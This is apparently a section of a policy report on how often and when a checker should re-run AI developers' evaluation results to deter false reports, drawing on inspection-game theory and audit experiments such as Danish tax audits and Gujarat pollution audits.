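*Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, compares two ways of paying private regulators of AI companies. The paper is about unsafe development rather than false reports, but its regulators face much the same choice as a checker. The government licenses them, and every AI company must use one. A regulator can either invest in good tools and staff or save the money and detect nothing. Investing costs 1 and, in the main example, gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting unsafe conduct. The companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. They are racing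 for a market, and cutting corners makes them 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster. A company that is caught must slow to half the safe speed.

Under the first scheme, the government pays a regulator 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under the second, it pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. The companies in the next table behave safely only when they face a good regulator.

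| Regulator's choice | What companies do | Profit if paid for catches | Profit if paid unless it misses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Don't invest | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

A good regulator that is paid for catching unsafe companies loses its investment, because it deters them all and has none left to catch. Regulators therefore don't invest, and companies cut corners. A bounty of 1.2 is also too small to cover the investment, because a regulator that catches 60% of unsafe companies would earn only 0.72 even if every company were unsafe. A larger bounty would fail too, as long as companies can tell in advance that a regulator is good. Under the second scheme, the regulator is paid for deterring unsafe conduct, so investing is worthwhile if the payment is greater than the cost of the investment.

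Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Paying regulators for catching unsafe conduct had almost no effect. With the second scheme, many regulators invested, and unsafe conduct fell but didn't disappear. Companies sometimes drifted into behaving safely whatever the regulator did. As in the checker's original problem, regulators then stopped investing because there was no unsafe conduct to miss, and unsafe conduct returned.

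The second scheme has an advantage only if companies can see how good their checker is before they act. If they can't, the checker gains the same amount, *g*, from catching a false result whether it earns a bounty or avoids losing its pay, and misreporting settles at *c*/(*wg*) under both schemes. Changing how the checker is paid therefore can't replace making its reruns visible.

The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it found out only one time in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. To find out what a checker missed in AI evaluations, the government would need to repeat some of the checker's reruns or have a second checker do so. The model leaves out collusion too, although Bova and colleagues warn that companies may find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems.

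They also consider a government that regulates companies directly and always invests in good detection. They still prefer a market of private regulators, even though the government deters unsafe conduct more reliably, because the government also slows companies down when risks are low and society would be better off with faster progress. That objection is weak when applied to reruns, since society rarely benefits from a false test result.

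Paying regulators for catches may also lead them to exaggerate or invent violations. Bova and colleagues add that a reputation system has the same effect if it gives the highest ratings to regulators who catch the most companies. Punishing false accusations helps up to a point. In the model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, strengthening very weak penalties for wrongful arrest reduces both false arrests and crime, because careless investigations had been undermining deterrence. Once penalties are stronger, raising them further still reduces false arrests but can let crime rise.

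A government could also plant false results to give the checker a reason to rerun evaluations. With the cooperation of some developers, it would alter a few scores before the checker saw them and keep the true ones sealed. In the earlier example, reruns are worth their cost once more than 6.25% of results are false. Planted results count towards that share as long as the checker can't recognise them and earns as much for catching them as for catching other false results. The government would know which planted results the checker had missed.

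## Timing reruns across successive models and reports

A developer publishes new results with each model, so it faces the same checker repeatedly. If the checker can do only a few reruns a year, it has to decide each time whether to use one or save it for later. The developer can usually see what the checker decides, so once the last rerun of the year is gone, it can lie safely until the next year's reruns become available.

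### Two releases and one rerun

Dresher's 1962 game models this problem. The inspector has a limited number of inspections, which the inspectee can count, and the inspectee cheats at most once. The inspector finds a violation only by inspecting in the period when it occurs.

This example has two releases and one rerun. The developer gains 1 from an undetected lie, loses 1 from a caught one and gets 0 from honesty, and the checker's payoffs are the opposite. At the second release, if the checker has already used its rerun, the developer lies and gains 1. If the checker still has the rerun, it will use it, so the developer reports honestly and gets 0. These payoffs fill the "honest" column of the next table, which shows the developer's payoff from each choice at the first release.

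| | Developer honest about first release | Developer lies about first release |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker re-runs first release** | +1 (it lies about the second) | −1 |
| **Checker saves its rerun** | 0 | +1 |

If the checker re-runs the first release with probability *p*, a developer that lies about that release gains (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average. If the developer waits, it gains *p* on average, the chance that the rerun will be used up by the second release. These gains are equal when *p* is 1/3, and both are then 1/3. In equilibrium, the probability that the developer lies about the first release is also 1/3.

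A checker that tossed a coin to decide which of the two releases to rerun would do worse. The developer would wait to see whether the checker used its rerun on the first release, lie about the second only if it had, and expect a payoff of 1/2. If the developer couldn't see which release the checker had chosen, the same coin toss would reduce the value of lying to zero, so the developer's whole advantage comes from seeing whether the rerun has been used.

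Dresher assumed that inspections never miss a violation. If a rerun exposes only 80% of lies, the same calculation gives about 0.38 for both the rerun probability and the developer's expected gain. Longer games with errors are harder to solve. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus allowed for both missed violations and false alarms, but found only some special solutions for the sequential case.

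### More releases and more lies

Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods by the same method. Each release is a small table like the one above, and its entries are the values of the shorter games that could follow. Suppose that *n* releases and *m* reruns remain, and that a caught lie costs the developer *b* times what an undetected one would bring. Define

*s*(*n*, *m*) = *b*^*m* + *n* × *b*^(*m*−1) + … + C(*n*, *m*),

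where the general term is C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m*−*i*), and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The checker should re-run the next release with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). For a developer that plans one lie, the game is worth C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*) times the gain from that lie.

With the usual gain of 50 million dollars and penalty of 200 million, *b* is 4. A rerun rate of 20% would be enough to deter a lie if the developer could not predict which releases the checker would rerun. The next table shows what happens when the developer can count the reruns, again assuming that reruns always expose a lie.

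| Releases | Reruns | Chance of re-running the first release | Developer's expected gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 11% | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 13% | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 14% | 14 |
| 5 | 2 | 17% | 7 |

In the first three rows, the checker has enough reruns for exactly 20% of releases, but the developer still gains by lying. With five releases and one rerun, the checker re-runs each of the first four releases with probability 1/9 and the last with probability 5/9. The last release needs most of the probability because a developer that had seen no rerun by then would otherwise know it could lie safely.

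Von Stengel also allows the inspectee to violate several times. With three releases, one rerun and payoffs of +1 and −1, the checker re-runs the first release with probability 1/4 whether the developer plans one lie or two, although the game is worth 1/2 to the developer with one planned lie and 3/4 with two. This helps the checker, which never learns whether the releases it skipped contained lies. He proves that the inspector can ignore the number of planned violations only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain it would have brought. He also assumes that a caught inspectee keeps its earlier gains, so a checker that could take them back would do better.

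### What commitment changes

Von Stengel finds that an inspector that can commit to its inspection probabilities should use the same ones as before, but the inspectee now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once none are left, it violates as often as it planned to. In the game with two releases, the developer is honest about the first and lies about the second if the checker has already used its rerun, which happens a third of the time.

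The developer still expects to gain 1/3, and if the checker's payoffs are exactly opposite, the checker expects to lose 1/3. But a real checker would rather have an honest report than a caught lie. Suppose it loses 0.5 from a caught lie and 1 from an undetected one. Without commitment, the developer lies about the first release with probability 2/3, and about one of the two releases with probability 7/9. With commitment, the chance of a lie falls to 1/3, and the checker's expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

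Committing to reruns can't deter a developer that knows the checker has none left. One remedy is to drop the fixed allowance and decide at random, separately for each release, whether to rerun, so that one rerun doesn't make later ones less likely. At a rate of 20%, the checker would need one rerun on average for five releases, but more than two about 6% of the time. Budgeting is easier for a checker that covers many developers. For 100 releases it would need 20 reruns on average, and a budget of 28 would be enough about 98% of the time.

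The checker could instead hide its reruns until all the reports are in. This is difficult if it has to ask the developer for access to each model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators work continuously inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. The paper is mainly about how companies use AI internally, but evaluators with that access might also be able to re-run a test without telling the company which one, unless the company tracked their activity on its systems.

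A third possibility is to re-run the evaluations behind old reports. Unlike Dresher's inspector, who can't detect past violations, a checker can do so if the developer has kept the model, the tasks and the code. In the game with two releases, the checker could wait for both reports and then toss a coin to decide which to re-run, which would reduce the developer's expected gain to zero. The drawback is that a developer may have profited from a false result for months before the rerun. If it keeps the whole gain even when caught, the required rerun rate in the main worked example rises from 25% to 31%.

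### Random or scheduled checks

A checker that can go back to old reports must still decide when to do it, and whether to tell anyone in advance. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study this choice for a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random, but effort makes it more likely to be high. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it, and each inspection reveals its true quality to everyone. There are no fines, and the regulator can commit to its policy. The firm keeps up its effort as long as, at every moment,

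E[e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)] ≥ *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*,

where *T* is the time until the next inspection, E denotes an average, *r* is the firm's discount rate, *λ* measures how quickly quality changes and *k* is the cost of effort. The left side is larger when the next inspection is likely to come soon.

If *r* + *λ* is 1 per year and the right side is 1/2, inspections on known dates can be at most 8.3 months apart, while random inspections at a constant rate can average one a year. Known dates require more frequent inspections because the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection. The regulator has to set the interval short enough to deter slacking at that moment, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the time. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, finds that US nursing homes reduce effort after an inspection and increase it as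 the next one approaches.

Random checks are best in this model if the regulator cares only about the firm's effort. But the regulator may also want the information itself, for example to help families choose schools. A random inspection can come so soon after the last one that the regulator learns almost nothing new. If information matters enough and the firm needs little encouragement, fixed dates are better. Between these two cases, Varas and colleagues find that a mixture is best. Each firm gets a "holiday" without inspections after it is inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to a pool that it inspects at random.

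In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023, revised 2025), Ball and Knoepfle consider an agent whose project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely. The principal pays for inspections and fires the agent if one reveals shirking. Ball and Knoepfle find that predictable inspections are best if work mainly produces breakthroughs, and that random inspections are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

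Whether inspections should be random or on a fixed date depends on how shirking changes the length of the project. A guard who shirks may cause a disaster before a distant inspection arrives, so the guard worries mainly about inspections that might come soon. With random timing, an inspection could come any day. A researcher who shirks delays the breakthrough and so expects to still be working when a later inspection comes. A fixed date is then enough to deter shirking, and the principal avoids some early inspections of projects that are about to succeed anyway.

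AI reporting doesn't fit either model closely, because a false report is a single act on a known date, whereas effort is continuous. As with the choice of results within one report, the developer must be unable to predict the selection when it files, but the date of the rerun can be public. For instance, a checker could hold a public lottery on the first day of each quarter, covering all reports filed in the previous quarter. Insofar as the comparison works, honest reporting is more like preventing breakdowns than producing breakthroughs, which also favours random selection. The argument about information supports an exception for a few high-stakes results, such as a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which the checker might always re-run.

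A holiday would be a mistake if it exempted reports from ever being re-run. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a firm that slacks during its holiday may still have low quality at the next inspection. But a developer could lie during its holiday and be honest afterwards, and the checker would find the lie only by re-running the earlier report.

Predictable checks have another advantage if the checker can't commit to an inspection plan. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational Enforcement* (2021), a firm stops complying once it sees the regulator miss an inspection that was due, so the regulator carries out its inspections to protect its reputation for vigilance. If the timing were random, the firm couldn't tell whether the regulator had skipped an inspection or none had been due. Wagner and Knoepfle find that fixed dates are best for a regulator without commitment, and can even bring full effort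 and truthful disclosure, because the effects of slacking last long enough for a later inspection to find them. Inspections would still be cheaper if the regulator could commit to random timing. To make that possible, they suggest that one institution choose the inspections and another carry them out, with records that anyone can verify. A quarterly draw would have some of both advantages, since the inspections would be random but everyone would notice if the checker failed to hold the draw.

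A checker may also keep inspecting because it wants the data that inspections produce. In *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), this motive keeps the inspector vigilant and lowers the rate of violations. Reruns could have a similar side benefit if a checker learned from them which kinds of evaluation developers were most likely to misreport.

### A simulation of twelve reporting rounds

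Burnat and Davidson show how much an audit policy depends on keeping secret which rounds will be audited. In their simulation, a firm reports a figure covering 1,000 cases in each of twelve rounds, which they compare to six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. They tested five audit policies against a firm that added five percentage points to its figure in every round, and against one that did so only in rounds it knew the auditor would skip.

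| Audit policy | Rounds audited | Rounds before constant bias is caught | Bias only in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | 5 | 5.0 | never caught |
| Every third round | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 2.0 | never caught |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | varies | 1.3 | never caught |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample size | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 2.0 | never caught |
| Escalation | 4 and 8, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | never caught |

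The last column follows from the setup, since the firm reports honestly in every round the auditor checks. Even the escalation policy fails, because the firm is honest in rounds 4 and 8 and so never gives the auditor a reason to escalate. Choosing the rounds at random doesn't help if the auditor then publishes the list.

Burnat and Davidson repeated the test with four random rounds that the auditor kept secret. A firm that added five points in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guessed which rounds the auditor had chosen and lied in the others was also caught in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average. Such a firm escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, which has a probability of one in 495.

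A more cautious firm would lie only once, and four secret audits in twelve rounds would catch that lie a third of the time. With the usual gain and penalty, the lie would still lose the firm about 33 million on average, so the secret schedule would deter the firm.

Secrecy doesn't help if an audit can't detect the lie. As described earlier, a firm that cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 went undetected under every fixed schedule and was caught only by the minimum sample size rule. The escalation policy never formally flagged the firm either. Its auditor noticed a gap of more than four points at the first audit and audited eight rounds in total, but the gap stayed within the statistical margin for 100 cases.

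The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated audits, as it does with many reruns of one report. At a rate of 5% per audit, an honest firm has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four audits. Burnat and Davidson tried a stricter standard that keeps the overall chance near 5%. It made no difference for a firm with the constant five-point bias. But when the auditor checked every third round, a firm that reported the best of five estimates lasted 4.2 rounds on average under the stricter standard, instead of 2.7.

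The simulation tests audit rules and can't show how firms would behave. Burnat and Davidson chose the five-point bias because it produces the effects they wanted to study. Their auditor knows the true figure exactly. They include no gains, penalties or damage to reputation, and the firm continues with its plan after being caught. They also warn that they tried only two simple strategies against the secret schedule.

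### Rates that depend on a developer's record

None of these schedules gives a developer a lasting reason to care about its record. A checker could instead re-run some developers' results more often than others', depending on what earlier checks had found. Joseph Greenberg proposed a scheme of this kind for tax audits in 1984, and Winston Harrington proposed a related one for pollution inspections in 1988. Both worked out how much the checker could gain.

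Greenberg's scheme has three groups. If it were applied to AI developers, all of them might start on an ordinary list. A developer caught lying would move to a watch list and return to the ordinary list once it passed a rerun. A developer caught lying while on the watch list would move to the third group, and the checker would re-run every report it filed from then on.

Suppose the checker re-runs 5% of reports from both the ordinary list and the watch list, and reruns always expose a lie. With the usual gain and penalty, a lie has an expected profit of 37.5 million. Suppose also that the developer values the profit from each report 2% less than the profit from the one before. On the ordinary list, it lies whenever it can. On the watch list, honesty is worth about 779 million to it, counting the profits it expects after returning to the ordinary list. A single lie followed by honesty is worth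 only about 762 million, because the developer risks losing those profits permanently. It therefore reports honestly until it gets off the watch list.

Developers move between the two lists at the same rate in each direction, so in the long run half of all reports are honest. If the checker re-ran 5% of every developer's reports regardless of their records, no reports would be honest. If it re-ran 20% of the reports from a quarter of the developers and none from the rest, a quarter of all reports would be honest. Using records doubles that share with the same number of reruns, because a developer risks losing future profits as well as paying the fine.

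Greenberg proved a much stronger result for taxpayers who care as much about the distant future as about today. With any audit budget, however small, the tax agency can make the share of evaders as low as it likes. It releases people from the watch list much more slowly than it adds them, so almost everyone is on the list and complying. Harrington's scheme has only two groups, and he used it to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

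These schemes have serious drawbacks for AI evaluations. They keep developers honest on the watch list by letting them profit from lying on the ordinary one, which would be hard to defend if the lies concerned dangerous capabilities. They also work only if developers are patient enough. The developer in the example would lie on the watch list too if it discounted each later report by 5% instead of 2%. False alarms can also lead to permanent reruns for an honest developer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of this over 100 reports on the watch list would be 22%, unless the checker investigated before acting.

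A watch list can work without tolerating lies if being on it is costly even for honest developers. Suppose a listed developer must wait for a rerun before each release, each delay costs it 20 million, and it stays on the list for ten releases. Ignoring discounting, the list adds 200 million to the penalty for lying. In the main worked example, this would reduce the required rerun rate for everyone else from 25% to 14%.

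*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender always tells the truth and a sender who doesn't know whether the receiver always checks. The receiver checks less often as the sender passes more checks, and a temporary punishment can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. A checker of AI evaluations might likewise re-run fewer results from developers with good records. But a developer's honesty about a minor model is weak evidence that it will be honest about a release on which it has ten times as much to gain, so the rerun rate should still depend on the stakes.

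An audit can also cover a laboratory's whole publication record. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 laboratories that compete by publishing. Laboratories that put less effort into each study publish more papers, but more of those papers are wrong. The laboratories that publish most are also more likely to produce new laboratories that copy their habits. Without audits, quality collapsed in 99.8% of simulations. Each audit reviewed the publications of one laboratory with at least 50 papers, and the laboratory was closed if its rate of false findings was in the worst third. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

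Comparing these much lower rates with the 20% or 25% in the examples above is misleading, because the simulated laboratories don't weigh the gain from careless work against the risk of an audit. Instead, Barnett and colleagues assume that an audited laboratory and its relatives increase their effort afterwards, and most of the benefit came from this assumption. The audits they propose also wouldn't re-run experiments, because that would take too long. They estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year. Their results suggest that a trial would be worthwhile, but a checker can't use them to decide how many AI evaluations to re-run.

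### When developers change their methods

A developer caught misreporting may look for a new way to mislead people instead of becoming honest. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a regulator that invests in detection and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its violation. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. Because sanctions are limited, there are three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning.

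A moderate investment in better detection tools can fail, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a misleading way of running evaluations brings a developer 10 million a month until the checker recognises it, and inventing a new one costs 30 million, including the fine for the last. If recognition takes six months, each trick brings in 60 million, so the developer keeps inventing them and the checker handles two cases a year. Better tools might cut recognition to four months. Each trick would still bring in 40 million, so the developer would continue, and the checker would handle three cases a year while misleading results remained in circulation for as much of the year as before. The developer stops only when recognition takes less than three months.

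Jin and colleagues find a threshold of this kind in their model. Below it, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, halving the cost of a new trick to 15 million would require the checker to recognise each one within six weeks.

This problem is less serious for plain misreports. A rerun can expose an invented number regardless of how the developer came up with it, so the developer has to defeat the rerun itself, such as by giving the checker a different AI model. The theoretical model applies better to practices that a rerun would repeat, such as training on the test questions, because the checker needs a new kind of test for each of them. If the checker uses AI to flag suspicious reports for people to review, Jin and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms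 could matter as much as missed violations, since each false alarm takes up reviewers' time.

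## Laboratory and field experiments on audits

The rerun rates in the previous sections come from models in which developers and checkers work out their best choices and act on them, which real people may not do. Economists and sociologists have tested similar models by randomly varying penalties, audits or warnings and recording what people did. None of the experiments involved AI developers, so the results can support or weaken the models but can't supply a rerun rate.

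### Harsher penalties in the laboratory

When the checker chooses its own rerun rate, theory predicts that a larger penalty for misreporting will reduce reruns and leave misreporting unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory design to test this prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig.

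Participants first earned money in a quiz. A computer then assigned half of them to be potential thieves and half to be inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and two inspectors each watched one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check for a theft and received 10 points for finding one. A caught thief paid a fine of 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high fine, which separated the effect of the fine from the effect of practice.

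In the mixed equilibrium, people steal half the time under either fine, because at that rate an inspector's expected reward is 5 points, the same as the cost of inspecting. Inspectors check 83% of the time with the low fine and 20% with the high one, the rates at which theft breaks even.

Among the participants, the higher fine reduced inspections by much less than predicted and, contrary to the prediction, also reduced theft. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, the higher fine cut the odds of a theft by about two-thirds and affected theft more than inspection.

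The inspectors seem to have caused this by adjusting too little to the fine. They checked less than 83% of the time under the low fine, which made theft profitable, and more than 20% of the time under the high fine, which made it unprofitable. If they had checked half the time under both, thieves would have gained an average of 2 points per theft under the low fine and lost 7.5 under the high one. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who made random errors, either in judging how others behaved or in their own decisions, and concluded that people make both kinds. Random errors push the inspection rate towards 50%, so they would raise a rate that should be 20% and lower one that should be 83%.

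If a checker's staff adjust as slowly as the Leipzig inspectors did, a larger penalty would reduce misreporting even when the checker can't commit to a rerun rate. But the inspectors had only 15 rounds with each fine, and they saw only the decisions of the people they were matched with. A checker has years of records and may face pressure to cut reruns that find nothing. The experiment can't show how long the benefit of a larger penalty would last under that pressure.

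### Fines and bonuses

A bonus for passing a rerun helped in the models where the checker could commit to a rerun rate. Without commitment, a bonus can increase misreporting if the checker has to pay it. In the earlier example without commitment, 6.25% of results were false. If the checker also had to pay 5 million dollars to every developer that passed a rerun, reruns would be worthwhile only if at least 30% of results were false, so misreporting would rise to 30%. A fine that the checker keeps reduces misreporting, as in the model of Munich's ticket inspectors.

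In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) used a laboratory inspection game to test the theoretical predictions that fines deter non-compliance and bonuses encourage it. Fines did deter non-compliance, but the effect of bonuses was much weaker than predicted.

So a bonus may do less harm than the calculation above suggests. A government can avoid the risk altogether by paying the bonus itself, because the checker's incentive to re-run results would not change.

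### Random tax audits and warning letters

In laboratory games, people play for a few euros and know they are being studied. Tax agencies can run experiments with real money at stake. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

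Ordinary audit records are a poor guide to cheating because agencies audit the people they already suspect. Auditing a random sample avoids this problem. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a random sample of Danish taxpayers had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the tax agency, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from the 5% that only taxpayers reported.

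People don't receive the two kinds of income at random, so some of the difference might come from the sort of person who becomes self-employed. But the standard model of tax evasion would predict this gap, since misreported cash earnings are much harder to detect than misreported wages. Kleven and colleagues conclude that the standard model explains all their results once it distinguishes between the two kinds of income.

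Outsiders' tests of a released AI model partly check the developer's reported results, much as an employer's wage report checks a tax return, but they don't cover unreleased versions or private tests of dangerous capabilities. In the main worked example, a 20% chance of exposure by outsiders would deter a lie without any reruns. A checker should therefore focus on results that nobody else can test. If the Danish pattern holds for AI, it would find far more misreporting there.

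The second part of the Danish experiment tested how people respond to the threat of an audit. People the agency had audited in the first year had higher self-reported income in the second, which suggests that the audit raised their estimate of the risk. The threat letters also raised reported income, and those that threatened a certain audit had a larger effect than those that threatened a 50% chance of one.

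A later experiment in Uruguay found no such response to the stated odds. Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues worked with the tax authority to send about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms letters with varying information about audit probabilities and penalties. Firms that received information about audits paid more tax, but the size of the increase didn't depend on the probability in the letter. Bérgolo and colleagues compare audits to scarecrows and suggest that a message about audits frightens people into ignoring the odds.

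The two results may be compatible, because the Danish letters compared a 50% chance of an audit with a certain one, and a certain audit is much easier to understand than, say, a change from 20% to 25%. Neither experiment is evidence that small taxpayers calculate as precisely as the models assume. A warning seems to matter to them at least as much as the exact audit rate. This gives a checker a reason to publicise its reruns, but the fear a warning creates may fade as people learn how rarely audits happen.

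An experiment in Minnesota is more worrying for anyone who hopes to deter large companies. In 1995 the state wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers and told them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in 2001 that low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter paid more than those who didn't, especially if they had business or farm income they could hide. High-income taxpayers who received it reported owing less than their comparison group.

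The letter promised an examination, so uncertainty about being selected can't explain this. The wealthy taxpayers probably didn't expect the examination to find everything. Slemrod and colleagues suggest that such people see an audit as a negotiation and the tax return as their opening bid. In this report's terms, the rerun probability was close to one but the detection power was low. A developer might likewise dispute a failed rerun by arguing about the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts. It would have less to argue about if it had to submit the full set-up with its report and the checker published the permitted gap beforehand.

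### Pollution readings in Gujarat

The closest analogue to re-running evaluations comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures air and water pollutants. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

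The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for a random half of the plants. The last column of the table shows how each change fits the deterrence condition, treating the auditor as the party that might misreport.

| Change | Ordinary system | Reformed system | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
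|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | Less to gain from a false reading |
| Basic pay | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund | Less to gain, more to lose |
| Repeat measurements | None | 20% of readings | Higher chance of a check |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees | Larger penalty |

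Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, visiting the plant without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that the colleges would check 20% of readings but not which ones. In the second year their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' on average. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

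Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there had not been told this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
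| Ordinary system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and these firms also reported more violations at the plants under the reform. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest auditors joining the reform. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the colleges' measurements, the estimate for these firms was still in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

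False readings clustered just inside the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the ordinary system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading apparently prefers one that passes without looking unusual. A developer hiding a dangerous capability would have the same reason to report a score just below the threshold. A checker could look for such clusters in developers' published scores, although honest developers may also work to get just below a threshold.

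### What the repeat measurements contributed

Because all four changes came together, Duflo and colleagues say the experiment can't separate their effects. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would have worked on their own. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would have kept winning business despite the repeat measurements.

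Auditors at reformed plants reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. Their readings rose again, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, provided that nothing else changed at the reformed plants at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the repeat measurements made auditors report more accurately. During the last round of visits, when the colleges were checking plants under both systems, reports on ordinary plants were more accurate if the colleges had recently checked one of the auditor's clients. Auditors may have realised that the colleges could now check those plants too. A recent check made no difference at the reformed plants, where auditors already expected checks.

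Accuracy pay alone can't explain the auditors' honesty. By the study's estimates, taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel and laboratory work, while moving from the best-paid group to the worst-paid group cost only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's pay would have made more money by inventing the readings. Auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence, or preferred to be honest once no client was pressing them to lie.

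The 80% reduction probably overstates what re-running AI evaluations could achieve on its own, because random assignment and central pay also removed much of the auditors' gain from lying. Re-running a developer's evaluations does not reduce the developer's gain from misreporting. The whole Gujarat package would be easier to apply to outside evaluators whom developers hire, because a regulator could assign them at random, pay them from a common fund and re-run some of their tests.

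The 20% rate isn't comparable to the similar rates in the worked examples, because each auditor filed many readings and could expect several checks. An auditor who made 30 visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat, would have about a 0.1% chance of escaping every check. The scheme also judged auditors on their average error, which makes frequent small lies much easier to detect.

A checker of AI evaluations could do the same. Suppose a developer adds two points to every score, and the checker re-runs 16 of the evaluations with 500 fresh questions each. A single rerun has only a 16% chance of exposing the inflation. Averaging the gaps between reported and rerun scores across all 16 cuts the standard error from 3.1 points to 0.8, so a test of the average would expose the developer about 81% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate overall. Testing each result separately at the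 5% level would cause far more false alarms, as shown earlier. But averaging is little use against a developer that falsifies only one result, so the checker also needs to look at individual gaps.

### How the plants responded

Plants also polluted less when auditors reported more honestly. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at plants with ordinary ones. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Extreme readings at a few plants with ordinary audits account for part of the difference, and capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

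This pattern matches the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants only slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported them accurately. Similarly, accurate scores on tests of dangerous capabilities would have little effect on a developer unless a bad score had serious consequences. Those consequences would also give the developer more to gain from a false score, so stricter safety rules may require more reruns.

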